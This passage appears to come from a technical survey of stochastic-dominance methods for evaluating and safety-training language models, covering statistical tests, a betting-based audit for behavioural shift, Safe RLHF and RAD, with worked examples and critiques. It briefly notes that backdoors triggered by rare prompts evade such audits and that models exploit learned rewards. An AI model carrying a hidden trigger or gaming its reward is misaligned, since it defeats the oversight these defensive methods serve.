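Two of their findings matter for comparing versions of a model. First, when two distributions are nearly identical, as is likely after a minor update, the violation share is a ratio of two tiny gaps, so its confidence limit can be high even if the estimate is close to zero. Second, the ordinary bootstrap is not valid when the two curves coincide over a whole interval, as those of Policy A and the baseline do between costs of 4 and 5. Baíllo and colleagues provide a corrected bootstrap for such cases.

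In their simulations, with samples of 1,000 to 50,000, the test needed larger samples to reach its intended error rate when the curves crossed in a sparse upper tail, as they do for a policy like B and its baseline. The bootstrap has a more basic problem with rare harms, because it can only redraw harms that are already in the sample. If a catastrophe happens once in 10,000 responses, about 90 percent of samples of 1,000 contain none. The samples redrawn from them contain none either, so the confidence limit does not reflect that risk. The bootstrap confidence intervals that Song and Sun construct for the degree of almost dominance have the same problem, although an interval is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict.

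Light proves bounds that hold at every sample size and do allow for unseen catastrophes. They require a maximum cost, fixed in advance. If costs lie between 0 and $R$ and each policy gives $n$ responses, the bound adds a margin to the sampled unfavourable gap and subtracts the same margin from the sampled mean improvement. At 95 percent confidence the margin is

$$R\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{n}} \approx \frac{1.92\,R}{\sqrt n}.$$

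The largest tolerance still possible is then the raised gap divided by the sum of the raised gap and the lowered improvement. The next table gives results for policies A and B when the maximum cost is 15 and the samples happen to match the true distributions exactly.

| Responses from each policy | Limit on A's tolerance (true value 0) | Limit on B's tolerance (true value 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | none |
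| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

With 1,000 responses, the margin of 0.91 is larger than the mean improvement of 0.6, so the bound cannot even confirm that A has the lower mean. Obtaining any limit takes about 2,300 responses from each policy. If the scale ended at 150 instead of 15, the same limits would require 100 times as many responses, because a single unseen response could do ten times as much harm. These large samples are justified because the guarantee includes harms nobody has observed.

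The bound holds for all tolerances at once, so an evaluator can report the lowest one that the sample supports without correcting for the search. Light's bound for reference-weighted dominance has a similar form, but its margin grows without limit as the range of permitted weightings widens and the criterion approaches exact dominance. Davidson and Duclos had the same problem in the tails of the distributions.

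### Combining several metrics into one score

Nitsure and colleagues applied tests of almost dominance to language models in 2023. Because they had several metrics for each response, they first combined them into what they call a metrics portfolio. They convert each metric into a percentile among the responses of all the models in the comparison, with higher percentiles for better responses, and take a weighted geometric mean:

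$$R = \prod_i F_i(m_i)^{\lambda_i}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the response's value on metric $i$, $F_i$ converts it into a percentile, and the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. With two equally weighted metrics, percentiles of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6, while 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.1. A good result on one metric therefore can't easily offset a very poor result on another.

Percentiles put different metrics on a common scale, but they discard how much worse one response is than another. The most toxic response in the pool gets the lowest percentile whether it is slightly or vastly more toxic than the next. Converting a single metric to percentiles doesn't change first-order dominance, but it can change the second-order rankings, which Nitsure and colleagues recommend for assessing risk.

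Their first experiment compared how well 12 models followed instructions, using eight automatic metrics and 5,000 test examples. Google's Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, which leaderboards often use, but close to last by second-order dominance. The mean win rate counts how often a model's result beats another model's but ignores the size of the losses. For example, a randomly chosen response from policy B beats one from the baseline 67.5 percent of the time, counting ties as half, and would still do so if B's worst cost rose from 15 to 15,000.

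As a check, Nitsure and colleagues compared their rankings with one based on ratings by ChatGPT. Rankings by second-order dominance had a rank correlation of between 0.70 and 0.75 with the ChatGPT ranking, and ranking by mean win rate agreed with it less well. However, they had also used second-order dominance to turn ChatGPT's ratings into a ranking, so the check somewhat favours their method.

The second experiment measured the toxicity of five models on about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 harmless ones, with ten completions per prompt. Over all prompts, MosaicML's MPT 30B ranked first and the largest Llama 2 model ranked last. Within the Llama 2 family, toxicity increased with size. MPT did best on the toxic prompts, but the smallest Llama 2 model did best on the harmless ones, so the overall ranking depends on the mix of prompts. All these models are now obsolete, and the results are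 mainly of interest as an early use of the method.

The rankings come from average squared violation shares. Nitsure and colleagues note that with only two models, as when a developer compares a new version with its baseline, the test reduces to a limit of one half on the violation share. It then shows only which of the two squared gaps is larger, so a new version could pass with violations almost as large as its improvements.

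When more than two models are compared, the order of any two can depend on the others. Suppose models are ranked by their share of the squared gaps, where lower is better. Compared alone, the baseline ranks above policy B, with a share of 0.40 to B's 0.60. Adding two copies of policy A raises B's average share to 0.76 and the baseline's to 0.80, so B moves ahead even though neither policy has changed. A relative ranking can help someone choose among the available models, but it is unsuitable for certifying that one model is safer than another.

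### Tail risk in eleven models

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, compare 11 models by the CVaR of the worst 5 percent of prompts. Each model answered the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models acted as judges and scored every answer from 0 to 1 on bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. If $h_i$ is the combined score for one kind of harm, the cost of the answer is essentially

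$$L = -\sum_i \ln(1 - h_i),$$

which rises steeply as any of the scores approaches 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest tail risk, 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest, 8.40. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. The judges were not told which model had written an answer, but they may still favour answers that resemble their own.

The main results do not show what the abstract claims, that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk. The two models with the closest averages near the top of the ranking, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had means of 0.46 and 0.45 and tail risks of 3.50 and 3.78. Ranking all 11 models by mean instead of tail risk only swaps these two. Between the best and worst models, the means differ by a factor of almost 14 and the tail risks by a factor of five. The mean would therefore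 have ranked the models almost as well as tail risk did. This is evidence against the idea that models like policy B are common, though only for these prompts and this cost formula.

The formula strongly affects the tail. A score of exactly 1 would make the cost infinite, so Abhishek and colleagues add a millionth inside each logarithm, which limits the contribution of one kind of harm to 13.8. Adding a thousandth instead would limit it to 6.9. They say that only the order of the costs is meaningful, but a tail average also depends on how far apart they are.

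The worst 5 percent of 901 prompts is only about 45 prompts, so the estimates of tail risk are uncertain. Abhishek and colleagues sensibly calculate bootstrap intervals and group the models into tiers, giving a firm ranking only where the intervals do not overlap. They add that users may treat models in the same tier as interchangeable, which repeats the mistake of accepting a hypothesis because the data failed to reject it. All the models answered the same prompts, so a paired comparison might well separate two models whose intervals overlap. Harms that occur on fewer than about one in 300 prompts of this kind may not appear in the data.

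### Detecting change from a baseline

Developers update models often, and fully evaluating each version is expensive. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cheap check on whether a model still behaves like its baseline. The model and the baseline answer the same stream of prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer on a property such as toxicity.

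The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money. Before each new batch, a small neural network learns from the earlier scores how to tell the two versions apart, and the gambler bets that the difference will continue. If $b$ and $b'$ are the baseline's and the new version's scores on a prompt and $\phi$ is the function that the network has learned, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

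$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of change that the auditor is willing to tolerate. If the true change is within this tolerance, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as it does. Repeating an ordinary test in this way would produce too many false alarms.

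Richter and colleagues trained three open models further to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 responses, the test detected even the Llama 3 8B versions closest to the original in almost 80 percent of trials, and it needed fewer responses for versions that had changed more. When they compared each original model with itself, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5 percent of trials. They also trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks mostly unrelated to safety. This raised its average toxicity, and the test detected all five new versions when the tolerance was strict.

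An alarm shows that behaviour has changed, but the change may be for the better. In another experiment, Richter and colleagues compared the scores of translations by Llama 3 and Aya 23, a much better translator. The test gave an alarm in nearly every trial after only 100 samples. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) likewise tests for a difference in either direction, between a model's responses before and after a change to its input.

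The betting method could be adapted to detect only changes for the worse. The gambler would always bet that the new version has higher costs, using only functions $\phi$ that never fall as cost rises. With no tolerance, each prompt would multiply the wealth by $1 + \phi(C) - \phi(C_0)$, where $C$ and $C_0$ are the costs of the new version and the baseline. If the new version dominates, the average of $\phi(C)$ is no higher than that of $\phi(C_0)$, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. A wealth of 20 would then be strong evidence that the new version does not dominate the baseline. But this test again takes dominance as the null hypothesis, so the absence of an alarm would not show that the update was safe.

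Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the backdoor changes the probability of exceeding any cost level by at most one in a million. A test that uses a few thousand ordinary prompts will almost certainly not include the trigger.

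## Training a language model against a dominance constraint

A test of dominance can only accept or reject a finished policy. A developer can also build the comparison into training, so that a model learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its costs below the baseline's. Dominance is the constraint rather than the goal because, as *Beyond Expectations: Learning with Stochastic Dominance Made Practical* points out, a partial order leaves too many pairs unranked to define a best policy. Training instead maximizes a reward, the helpfulness score that a separately trained model gives each response.

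### Limits on average cost

Dai and colleagues began with a much stricter rule than the one they used. Their 2023 method, Safe RLHF, was meant to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every response to every prompt at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible responses, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; E[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[c(x,y)] \le \tau,$$

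where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost and $\tau$ is the limit. This replacement is what allows very safe responses to make up for harmful ones.

The method handles the limit with a multiplier $\lambda$, which sets the weight on cost. Training maximises the average of $r - \lambda c$, raising $\lambda$ while the mean cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise. A developer who fixed $\lambda$ in advance would have to guess the right value for each model and dataset.

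Training methods of this kind also discourage the policy $\pi$ from moving far from the baseline $\pi_0$, because a model trained only to maximize a learned reward starts to exploit the reward's errors. They subtract $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x))$ from the reward of each response, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

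Safe RLHF checks the cost limit only on the responses it samples, so the finished model may exceed it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) set aside some of the prompts, train on the rest, and use the set-aside prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's mean cost. If the bound is above $\tau$, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can go back to the baseline. The chance of returning a model whose true mean cost exceeds $\tau$ is then at most a chosen $\delta$.

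To make it likelier that a model passes, training uses a deliberately pessimistic limit,

$$\text{mean cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation} \le \tau,$$

where $K$ shrinks as the samples grow. This has a side effect on policies like B. With $\delta = 0.1$, 4,000 test prompts and training batches of 64 responses, their formula gives a $K$ of about 0.69. The left-hand side is then 3.9 for policy A, 4.7 for the baseline and 5.2 for B, so training favours A over B although their means are equal. The final test barely distinguishes them, since its upper limits are about 2.25 for A and 2.29 for B. The protection against B also depends on the batch size, which has nothing to do with how bad B's worst response is.

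In 30 trials at $\delta = 0.1$, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. That is just enough to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 10 percent. In one trial at each of five limits, Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest, −9 and −12, while the high-confidence version met all five.

The guarantee covers only the mean cost. It assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test and that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed. The second assumption fails if a rare harm dominates the mean. For example, a harm with a cost of 5,000 that occurs once in 10,000 responses adds 0.5 to the mean, but 67 percent of samples of 4,000 responses contain no such harm. Learned costs seldom vary that much, so the zero point may be the more serious problem. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without safe and unsafe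 labels. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not determine which cost counts as zero, so the meaning of the limit is uncertain even though the guarantee is precise.

### A multiplier for every cost level

A limit on the mean needs one multiplier. Second-order dominance sets a limit at every threshold $t$,

$$E[\max(C - t, 0)] \le E[\max(C_0 - t, 0)],$$

so it needs a multiplier $\lambda_t \ge 0$ for each. Adding up the penalties gives a response with cost $c$ a total penalty of

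$$h(c) = \sum_t \lambda_t \max(c - t, 0).$$

Each term is flat up to its threshold and then rises in a straight line, so $h$ never falls and its slope never decreases, which is how a risk-averse person judges harm. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, proved the general result for gains, where the multipliers are concave nondecreasing utility functions. For first-order dominance, the limits apply to the probability of exceeding each cost level, and each multiplier adds a step instead of a slope. The penalty can then be any nondecreasing step function, which matches the result in *Semi-infinite probabilistic optimization* that the multipliers are piecewise constant nondecreasing utility functions.

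Safe RLHF is the special case $h(c) = \lambda c$, which weighs harm as a risk-neutral person would. It adjusts the overall weight on harm, while a dominance constraint also adjusts the weight on each part of the harm scale. The multiplier is zero at any threshold where the policy is strictly better than required, so only thresholds that restrict the policy receive weight.

For example, suppose a developer can use any random mixture of policies A and B, and B is more helpful. If a share $m$ of responses comes from B, the expected amount by which harm exceeds 9 is $0.6m$, compared with zero for the baseline. The constraint therefore rules out any use of B. One penalty that enforces it is a multiple of $\max(c - 9, 0)$, which reflects the preferences of a person who cares only about harm above 9 and whose objection is enough to rule out B.

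The function $h$ also shows what the best policy looks like. If the developer could set the probability of each response directly, the solution would be

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - h(c(x,y))}{\beta}\right).$$

The formula scales the baseline's probabilities up for helpful responses and down for harmful ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, each extra 0.23 of penalty makes a response ten times less likely relative to the others. A suitable $h$ always exists for a finite number of prompts and responses, because both kinds of dominance set linear constraints on the response probabilities and the baseline meets them. A neural network cannot set each probability separately, so the formula is only a guide for a real model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that applies the trade-off between reward and cost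 during text generation, without changing the model.

One can also write the constraint as a limit on CVaR for every share of worst outcomes. The multipliers are then weights on the CVaRs, and the weighted sum is a multiple of a spectral risk measure. *Subdifferentials of Convex Operators Valued in the Space of Integrable Functions* (2025) notes this connection to coherent measures of risk. A developer who chooses a spectral measure in advance is therefore setting weights that a full dominance constraint would determine during training.

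Dominance constraints are computationally difficult because standard formulations add a number of variables that grows with the square of the number of possible outcomes. Dai, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, avoid this by working with random samples. At each iteration, their algorithm finds the thresholds at which the current sample violates dominance, puts the multiplier's weight there and adjusts the decision to reduce the violation. For first-order dominance, they replace each step in the penalty with a smooth curve, because a step has no useful slope. They also limit the multiplier's total weight, which relaxes the constraint. They tested the method on problems in finance and supply chains, but the same procedure of finding the worst violations and reducing them would also suit a language model.

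### Alignment via optimal transport

Melnyk and colleagues apply dominance to responses that people chose or rejected, without a separate measure of harm. Their method scores each response by

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

which is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the baseline.

The method has two forms. The unpaired form requires the scores of all the chosen responses to dominate the scores of all the rejected ones, so no prompt needs both kinds of response. The paired form uses a chosen response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$ for each prompt. Over all prompts, the policy's values of $\log(\pi(y_+ \mid x)/\pi(y_- \mid x))$ must dominate the baseline's values of $\log(\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)/\pi_0(y_- \mid x))$. Higher values are better here, so "dominate" means having higher quantiles.

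Direct preference optimisation, the widely used method on which this one builds, instead trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one on each prompt. Suppose the chosen response scores 1 and the rejected one 2 on one prompt, while on another the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 0. The chosen response loses on the first prompt, but the chosen scores still dominate because, when sorted, they are 1 and 3 against 0 and 2. As with pooled costs, dominance over the whole dataset does not imply that the chosen response scores higher on each prompt.

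To train towards dominance, Melnyk and colleagues penalise the shortfall at each quantile. For a score $u$ from the distribution that should dominate and a score $v$ from the other, the penalty is a convex function of $u - v$, such as $\max(b - (u - v), 0)^2$ for some margin $b$. The total penalty equals the lowest total possible when transporting one distribution onto the other, where matching $u$ with $v$ incurs this penalty.

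For single numbers, sorting both sets of scores and matching them in order solves this transport problem. Two scores from each distribution, with $u_1 \le u_2$ and $v_1 \le v_2$, can be matched in order, with differences $u_1 - v_1$ and $u_2 - v_2$, or crosswise, with differences $u_1 - v_2$ and $u_2 - v_1$. The crosswise differences have the same sum but lie further apart, so their total under a convex penalty is never lower. Uncrossing two matches therefore never raises the total penalty, and repeating this leads to the sorted order. For 1,000 scores on each side, sorting takes roughly 10,000 steps, while a general transport plan has a million entries.

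The sorted order changes as the model learns, which could complicate calculating slopes. Melnyk and colleagues sort the scores, hold the matches fixed for one update, and then sort again. They also offer a "soft" sort, in which the matches change gradually.

### Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance

Chittepu and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2026. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), keeps the separate reward and cost models of Safe RLHF but replaces the limit on mean cost with a comparison of cost distributions:

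$$\max_\pi\; E[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_+ \ge \kappa.$$

Here $G_+$ is the favourable gap, the total amount by which the policy's quantiles of cost lie below the baseline's, and $\kappa$ is a required minimum. A round of training has five steps:

1. The policy gives two responses to each prompt in a batch, and the reward and cost models score them.
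2. The program pools the costs from all processors and computes their quantiles at $N$ fixed levels, for both the policy and the baseline.
3. It calculates the favourable gap as a transport cost and finds how the gap would change if each of the policy's quantiles moved slightly.
4. It converts these slopes into a bonus for each response and updates the policy.
5. It raises the multiplier $\lambda$ if the gap is below $\kappa$ and lowers it otherwise.

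In the third step, matching a policy response of cost $a$ with a baseline response of cost $b$ has a transport cost of $\max(b - a, 0)$. This function is convex, so the cheapest plan again matches the sorted costs, and its total is $G_+$. RAD nevertheless solves a smoothed version of the problem, which adds a reward for spreading each response over several matches. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of probability that links the policy's cost $a_i$ to the baseline's cost $b_j$, the smoothed problem is

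$$\min_P\; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\max(b_j - a_i, 0) + \chi \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

where $\chi$ controls the amount of smoothing. The program starts from a table with the entries $\exp(-\max(b_j - a_i, 0)/\chi)$. It rescales the rows so that each has the right total, then the columns, and repeats until both are right. These are called Sinkhorn iterations.

For example, suppose the policy's costs are 0 and 2 and the baseline's are 1 and 3. Matching them in order gives an average transport cost of 1, and matching them crosswise gives 1.5. With $\chi = 1$, the smoothed plan puts 62 percent of the probability on the ordered matches. With $\chi = 0.01$, which Chittepu and colleagues used, practically all of the probability is on the ordered matches. They introduced the smoothing because the sorted matches can jump when costs change slightly. But so little smoothing hardly differs from sorting,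 which would be simpler and exact.

The fourth step has to connect the quantiles to the policy. By definition, $F(Q(q)) = q$ for a continuous cost distribution, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution. Changing the model's parameters changes both $F$ and $Q$ but leaves $q$ the same, so

$$\nabla Q(q) = -\frac{\nabla F(c)}{f(c)} \quad \text{at } c = Q(q),$$

where $\nabla$ is the slope with respect to the parameters and $f$ is the probability density of the costs. Sampled responses are enough to estimate $\nabla F$, because $F(c)$ is just the probability that a response costs at most $c$. The density $f$ is unknown, and RAD leaves it out. Each response then receives the training signal

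$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,\mathbf{1}\big(c(x,y) \le q_i\big),$$

where $q_i$ is the policy's cost at quantile level $i$, $g_i$ is the rate at which the gap grows as $q_i$ falls, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The update makes a response more likely if its signal is higher than that of the other response to the same prompt, and less likely if it is lower. Because this needs no extra network to predict future rewards, RAD ran on two processors where Safe RLHF needed four.

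Leaving out the density matters most in the tail, where costs are sparse and $f$ is small. Suppose costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The density is 0.5 at the median and 0.01 at the 99th percentile, so the approximation shrinks the influence of the 99th percentile fifty times more than that of the median. Exponential quantile weights with $\lambda = 3$ weight the 99th percentile only about 4.3 times as heavily as the median, which is too little to offset the difference.

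The density is also avoidable. The favourable gap is the same area whether one adds it up over quantiles or over cost levels, and over cost levels its slope is

$$\nabla G_+ = \int \mathbf{1}\big(F(c) > F_0(c)\big)\,\nabla F(c)\,dc,$$

which contains no $f$. A response's bonus is then the total length of the cost range, above its own cost, where the policy is doing better than the baseline. A program could compute this from the same samples.

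### What a minimum favourable gap rewards

RAD's constraint does not limit the unfavourable gap. If policy B's worst cost rises from 15 to 40, its favourable gap stays at 1.2, so it still satisfies the constraint for any $\kappa$ up to 1.2. But its unfavourable gap rises from 0.6 to 3.1, and its mean cost rises from 2.2 to 4.7, above the baseline's 2.8. A limit on mean cost, the method RAD was meant to improve on, would have ruled out the changed policy.

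This happens because the gap is insensitive to quantiles at which the policy is worse. Without smoothing, the sampled gap is

$$G_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(q_{0,i} - q_i,\, 0),$$

where $q_{0,i}$ is the baseline's cost at the same level. If $q_i$ is below $q_{0,i}$, lowering it further increases the gap at a rate of $1/N$. If $q_i$ is above $q_{0,i}$, the term is zero and stays zero when $q_i$ moves slightly, so the slope is zero. Smoothing does not help in B's case. With smoothing, the slope at a policy cost depends only on how much of its probability the plan matches with costlier baseline responses, and no baseline response costs more than 9.

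The multipliers of Dentcheva and Ruszczyński suggest another way to see the problem. Let $h$ range over all ways of judging harm in which each further unit of cost adds between 0 and 1 unit of concern. Then

$$G_+ = \max_h\,\big\{E[h(C_0)] - E[h(C)]\big\}, \qquad G_- = \max_h\,\big\{E[h(C)] - E[h(C_0)]\big\}.$$

Each maximum comes from a person who counts harm only where it favours one side. For B, someone who ignores all harm above 9 sees an improvement of 1.2, however harmful the worst response is. Requiring $G_+ \ge \kappa$ therefore ensures that *at least one* such person sees enough improvement, whereas dominance requires that *nobody* sees a deterioration. The method of Melnyk and colleagues penalises shortfalls from the desired dominance, while RAD rewards violations of the opposite relation, in which the policy has the higher costs. Because dominance is a partial order, showing that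 the policy is not worse does not establish that it is better.

To compare the incentives, we move a small share of B's responses from a cost of 0 to a higher cost and measure how much each constraint's quantity worsens. The table gives this change per unit of probability moved, for B with a worst cost of 40. The third row ignores smoothing and counts ties between quantiles as no improvement. It also leaves out the density, so its values can be compared with each other but not with those in the other rows.

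| Cost of the response | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on mean cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| Minimum favourable gap, exact slope | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Minimum favourable gap, density left out | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Maximum unfavourable gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

RAD discourages the catastrophic response, since a response with a cost of 40 gets a lower bonus than a harmless one, but past a certain cost it doesn't discourage greater severity. B does better than the baseline only at cost levels below 6, so with the exact slope, responses with costs of 6, 40 and 400 all get the same bonus. Without the density, the bonus is the same for every cost above 3.

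If the policy's two responses to a prompt have costs of 6 and 40, which one training makes more likely depends only on the reward. Dai and colleagues illustrate a conflict between reward and cost with a question about how to become a serial killer, where the response that gives advice counts as both more helpful and more harmful. In such cases, the more harmful response may have the higher reward, and RAD's constraint does not counteract this.

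Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee requires the favourable gap to exceed the unfavourable one, but they say the unfavourable gap typically shrinks towards zero during training. The table suggests why this might be. As training moves probability from costly responses to harmless ones, the costliest responses also become rarer, and may eventually be rarer than under the baseline. A high $\kappa$ also helps, because a policy may be unable to reach it without improving at almost every quantile.

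However, this pressure lasts only until the gap reaches $\kappa$, after which the multiplier falls even if the unfavourable gap is still large. The pressure can also disappear too early when the weights are concentrated on the tail. Under the CVaR weights for the worst tenth, only B's worst response counts. B's weighted favourable gap is zero, so the constraint fails and the multiplier keeps rising, but the slope it multiplies is exactly zero, so the constraint gives training no direction in which to improve.

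### Capping the unfavourable gap

The obvious alternative is to require $G_- \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. The slope is then zero where the policy is better and positive where it is worse, so the whole penalty falls on B's catastrophe, as the last row of the table shows. The baseline also satisfies this cap, so a developer who wants an improvement must add a second requirement, such as a mean cost of at most $\mu_0 - \kappa$, where $\mu_0$ is the baseline's mean. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, policy A meets both requirements. B fails the cap because its unfavourable gap is 0.6, and C fails both requirements because it lowers the mean by only 0.1 and has an unfavourable gap of 0.3.

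A cap on the unfavourable gap also works better than a minimum favourable gap when policies are mixed. Suppose a baseline has costs of 0, 5 and 10 with equal probability. One policy has costs of 0, 0 and 10 with equal probability, and another always has a cost of 5. Each has a favourable gap of 1.67, so both meet a minimum of $\kappa = 1.5$. But a system that chooses between them at random for each response has a favourable gap of only 0.83 and fails. The unfavourable gap of a mixture is never more than the average of the gaps of its parts, so any mixture of policies that meet the cap also meets it. This property, convexity, which a minimum favourable gap lacks, makes the multiplier method reliable when a developer can set the response probabilities directly.

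Dentcheva and Yi provide a model for such a method. They minimise the objective plus a multiple of the distance to dominance, which in the first-order case is the unfavourable gap. Their formulas are for second-order dominance, where B's distance is also 0.6 because its worst cost has to fall to 9. They describe the penalty as exact when some available decision dominates the benchmark, meaning that a large enough multiple leads to a solution that dominates rather than one that only comes close.

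Sampling error makes a tight cap hard to use in training. By chance alone, two batches of 100 responses from the same example baseline would show an unfavourable gap of about 0.2 on average. With batches of 10,000, the gap would be about 0.02. A cap below the average gap for its batch size would penalise a policy for random variation. Neither kind of constraint can respond to a catastrophe that does not appear in the batch.

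A developer could also set separate requirements at several quantiles. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets users specify the improvement they want at any quantile, for one reward or several. A large improvement at the median then cannot make up for a shortfall at the 99th percentile, as it can when a single total covers the whole distribution. But these requirements do not limit costs beyond the highest chosen quantile. B's 0.9 quantile is 3, half the baseline's, and it would stay at 3 even if B's worst cost rose to 40.

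### Dominance for several users

All these methods compare one pooled distribution of scores, so they can make some people worse off. A different approach requires an improvement for each person separately and uses only their rankings of possible outputs. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) applies dominance across a range of reward functions to systems that learn by imitating demonstrations. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to learning from rankings. It defines a new policy as dominating the old one for a user if the new policy's average reward is at least as high under every reward function that agrees with the user's ranking. This is the agreement form of first-order dominance, applied to one person's ordering.

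Moving probability from one output to another preserves dominance for every user if they all rank the second output at least as high as the first. To apply this rule, the training algorithm goes through the users in random order and moves probability to each user's favourite output from outputs that all the users rank lower. It then trains the policy towards the result.

They tested the new method on a simulated robot that moves across a plane to a goal. Two users both wanted short paths, but only one of them wanted the robot to avoid certain regions. The new method improved the average reward by 0.62 standard deviations for the first user and 0.44 for the second. A competing method improved it by 1.80 for the first user but reduced it by 0.22 for the second. The competing method still did better on an equal mixture of the two users' rewards, improving it by 1.77 against 1.09, so leaving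 nobody worse off can mean a smaller combined improvement.

If the rankings were about harm, the same rule would reject the earlier policy that doubled the harm score for teenagers to benefit adults. The rule would also become more restrictive as the number of users grew, because any one user's ranking can block a move. The experiment had only two users and no language model, so it does not show how much a policy could still improve under this rule with thousands of users who disagree about what is harmful.

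## What the training experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, against Safe RLHF, which limits mean cost and is the method RAD was meant to improve on. RAD did about as well as Safe RLHF when it weighted every quantile equally. Several versions that put more weight on the worst responses did somewhat better.

### RAD against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues first trained the model on example answers from the Alpaca dataset to produce the baseline. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compare pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and for harm. They then trained RAD models with seven weightings, using three random seeds for each, and required a favourable gap of 10. Because the baseline's mean cost was about 0, they set Safe RLHF's limit to −10, which requires the same reduction in mean cost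 as RAD does if its unfavourable gap is zero.

The cost model classified 55 percent of the baseline's responses and 93 percent of Safe RLHF's as safe. The table gives the results for RAD, with standard deviations over the three runs. The last column comes from a separate test on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, in which GPT-4o-mini compared two models' responses and chose the less harmful one.

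| RAD weighting | Judged safe by the cost model (%) | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92 ± 5 | similar | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| 0.9 quantile (VaR) | 88 ± 10 | lower | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8 |
| CVaR of worst tenth | 97 ± 1 | lower | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |
| Linear | 94 ± 3 | lower | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9 |
| Wang | 96 ± 0 | similar | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5 |
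| Power | 96 ± 1 | similar | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1 | similar | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 |

Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently give a higher proportion of safe responses than Safe RLHF. The reported averages support this for five of the seven weightings. The other two, uniform and VaR, had lower averages than Safe RLHF and varied widely between runs.

All the RAD models beat the baseline on helpfulness, as scored by the reward model. Safe RLHF's responses were safe on 96 percent of the prompts where it was more helpful than the baseline, on 61 percent of the others, and on 93 percent overall. These figures imply that it was more helpful on roughly nine prompts in ten, and the same calculation gives a similar share for the Wang version of RAD. In every comparison with the baseline, the less helpful responses were more often unsafe, which is the opposite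 of what one would expect if training had made the models safer by making their answers less helpful.

### Results from an independent judge

On HarmBench, every trained model clearly beat the baseline. The RAD versions won 67 to 77 percent of their comparisons with the baseline and lost 11 to 25 percent, while Safe RLHF won 68 percent and lost 11.5 percent. The uniform version did worst, losing a quarter of its comparisons.

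The uniform and Wang versions lost to Safe RLHF slightly more often than they beat it. The other five won more often than they lost, but most of their margins are small compared with the variation between runs. The linear version's margin is about 5 points, and the standard deviation of its loss rate is 13. The power version has the most convincing result, with 30.4 ± 2.0 percent wins and 20.7 ± 2.7 percent losses.

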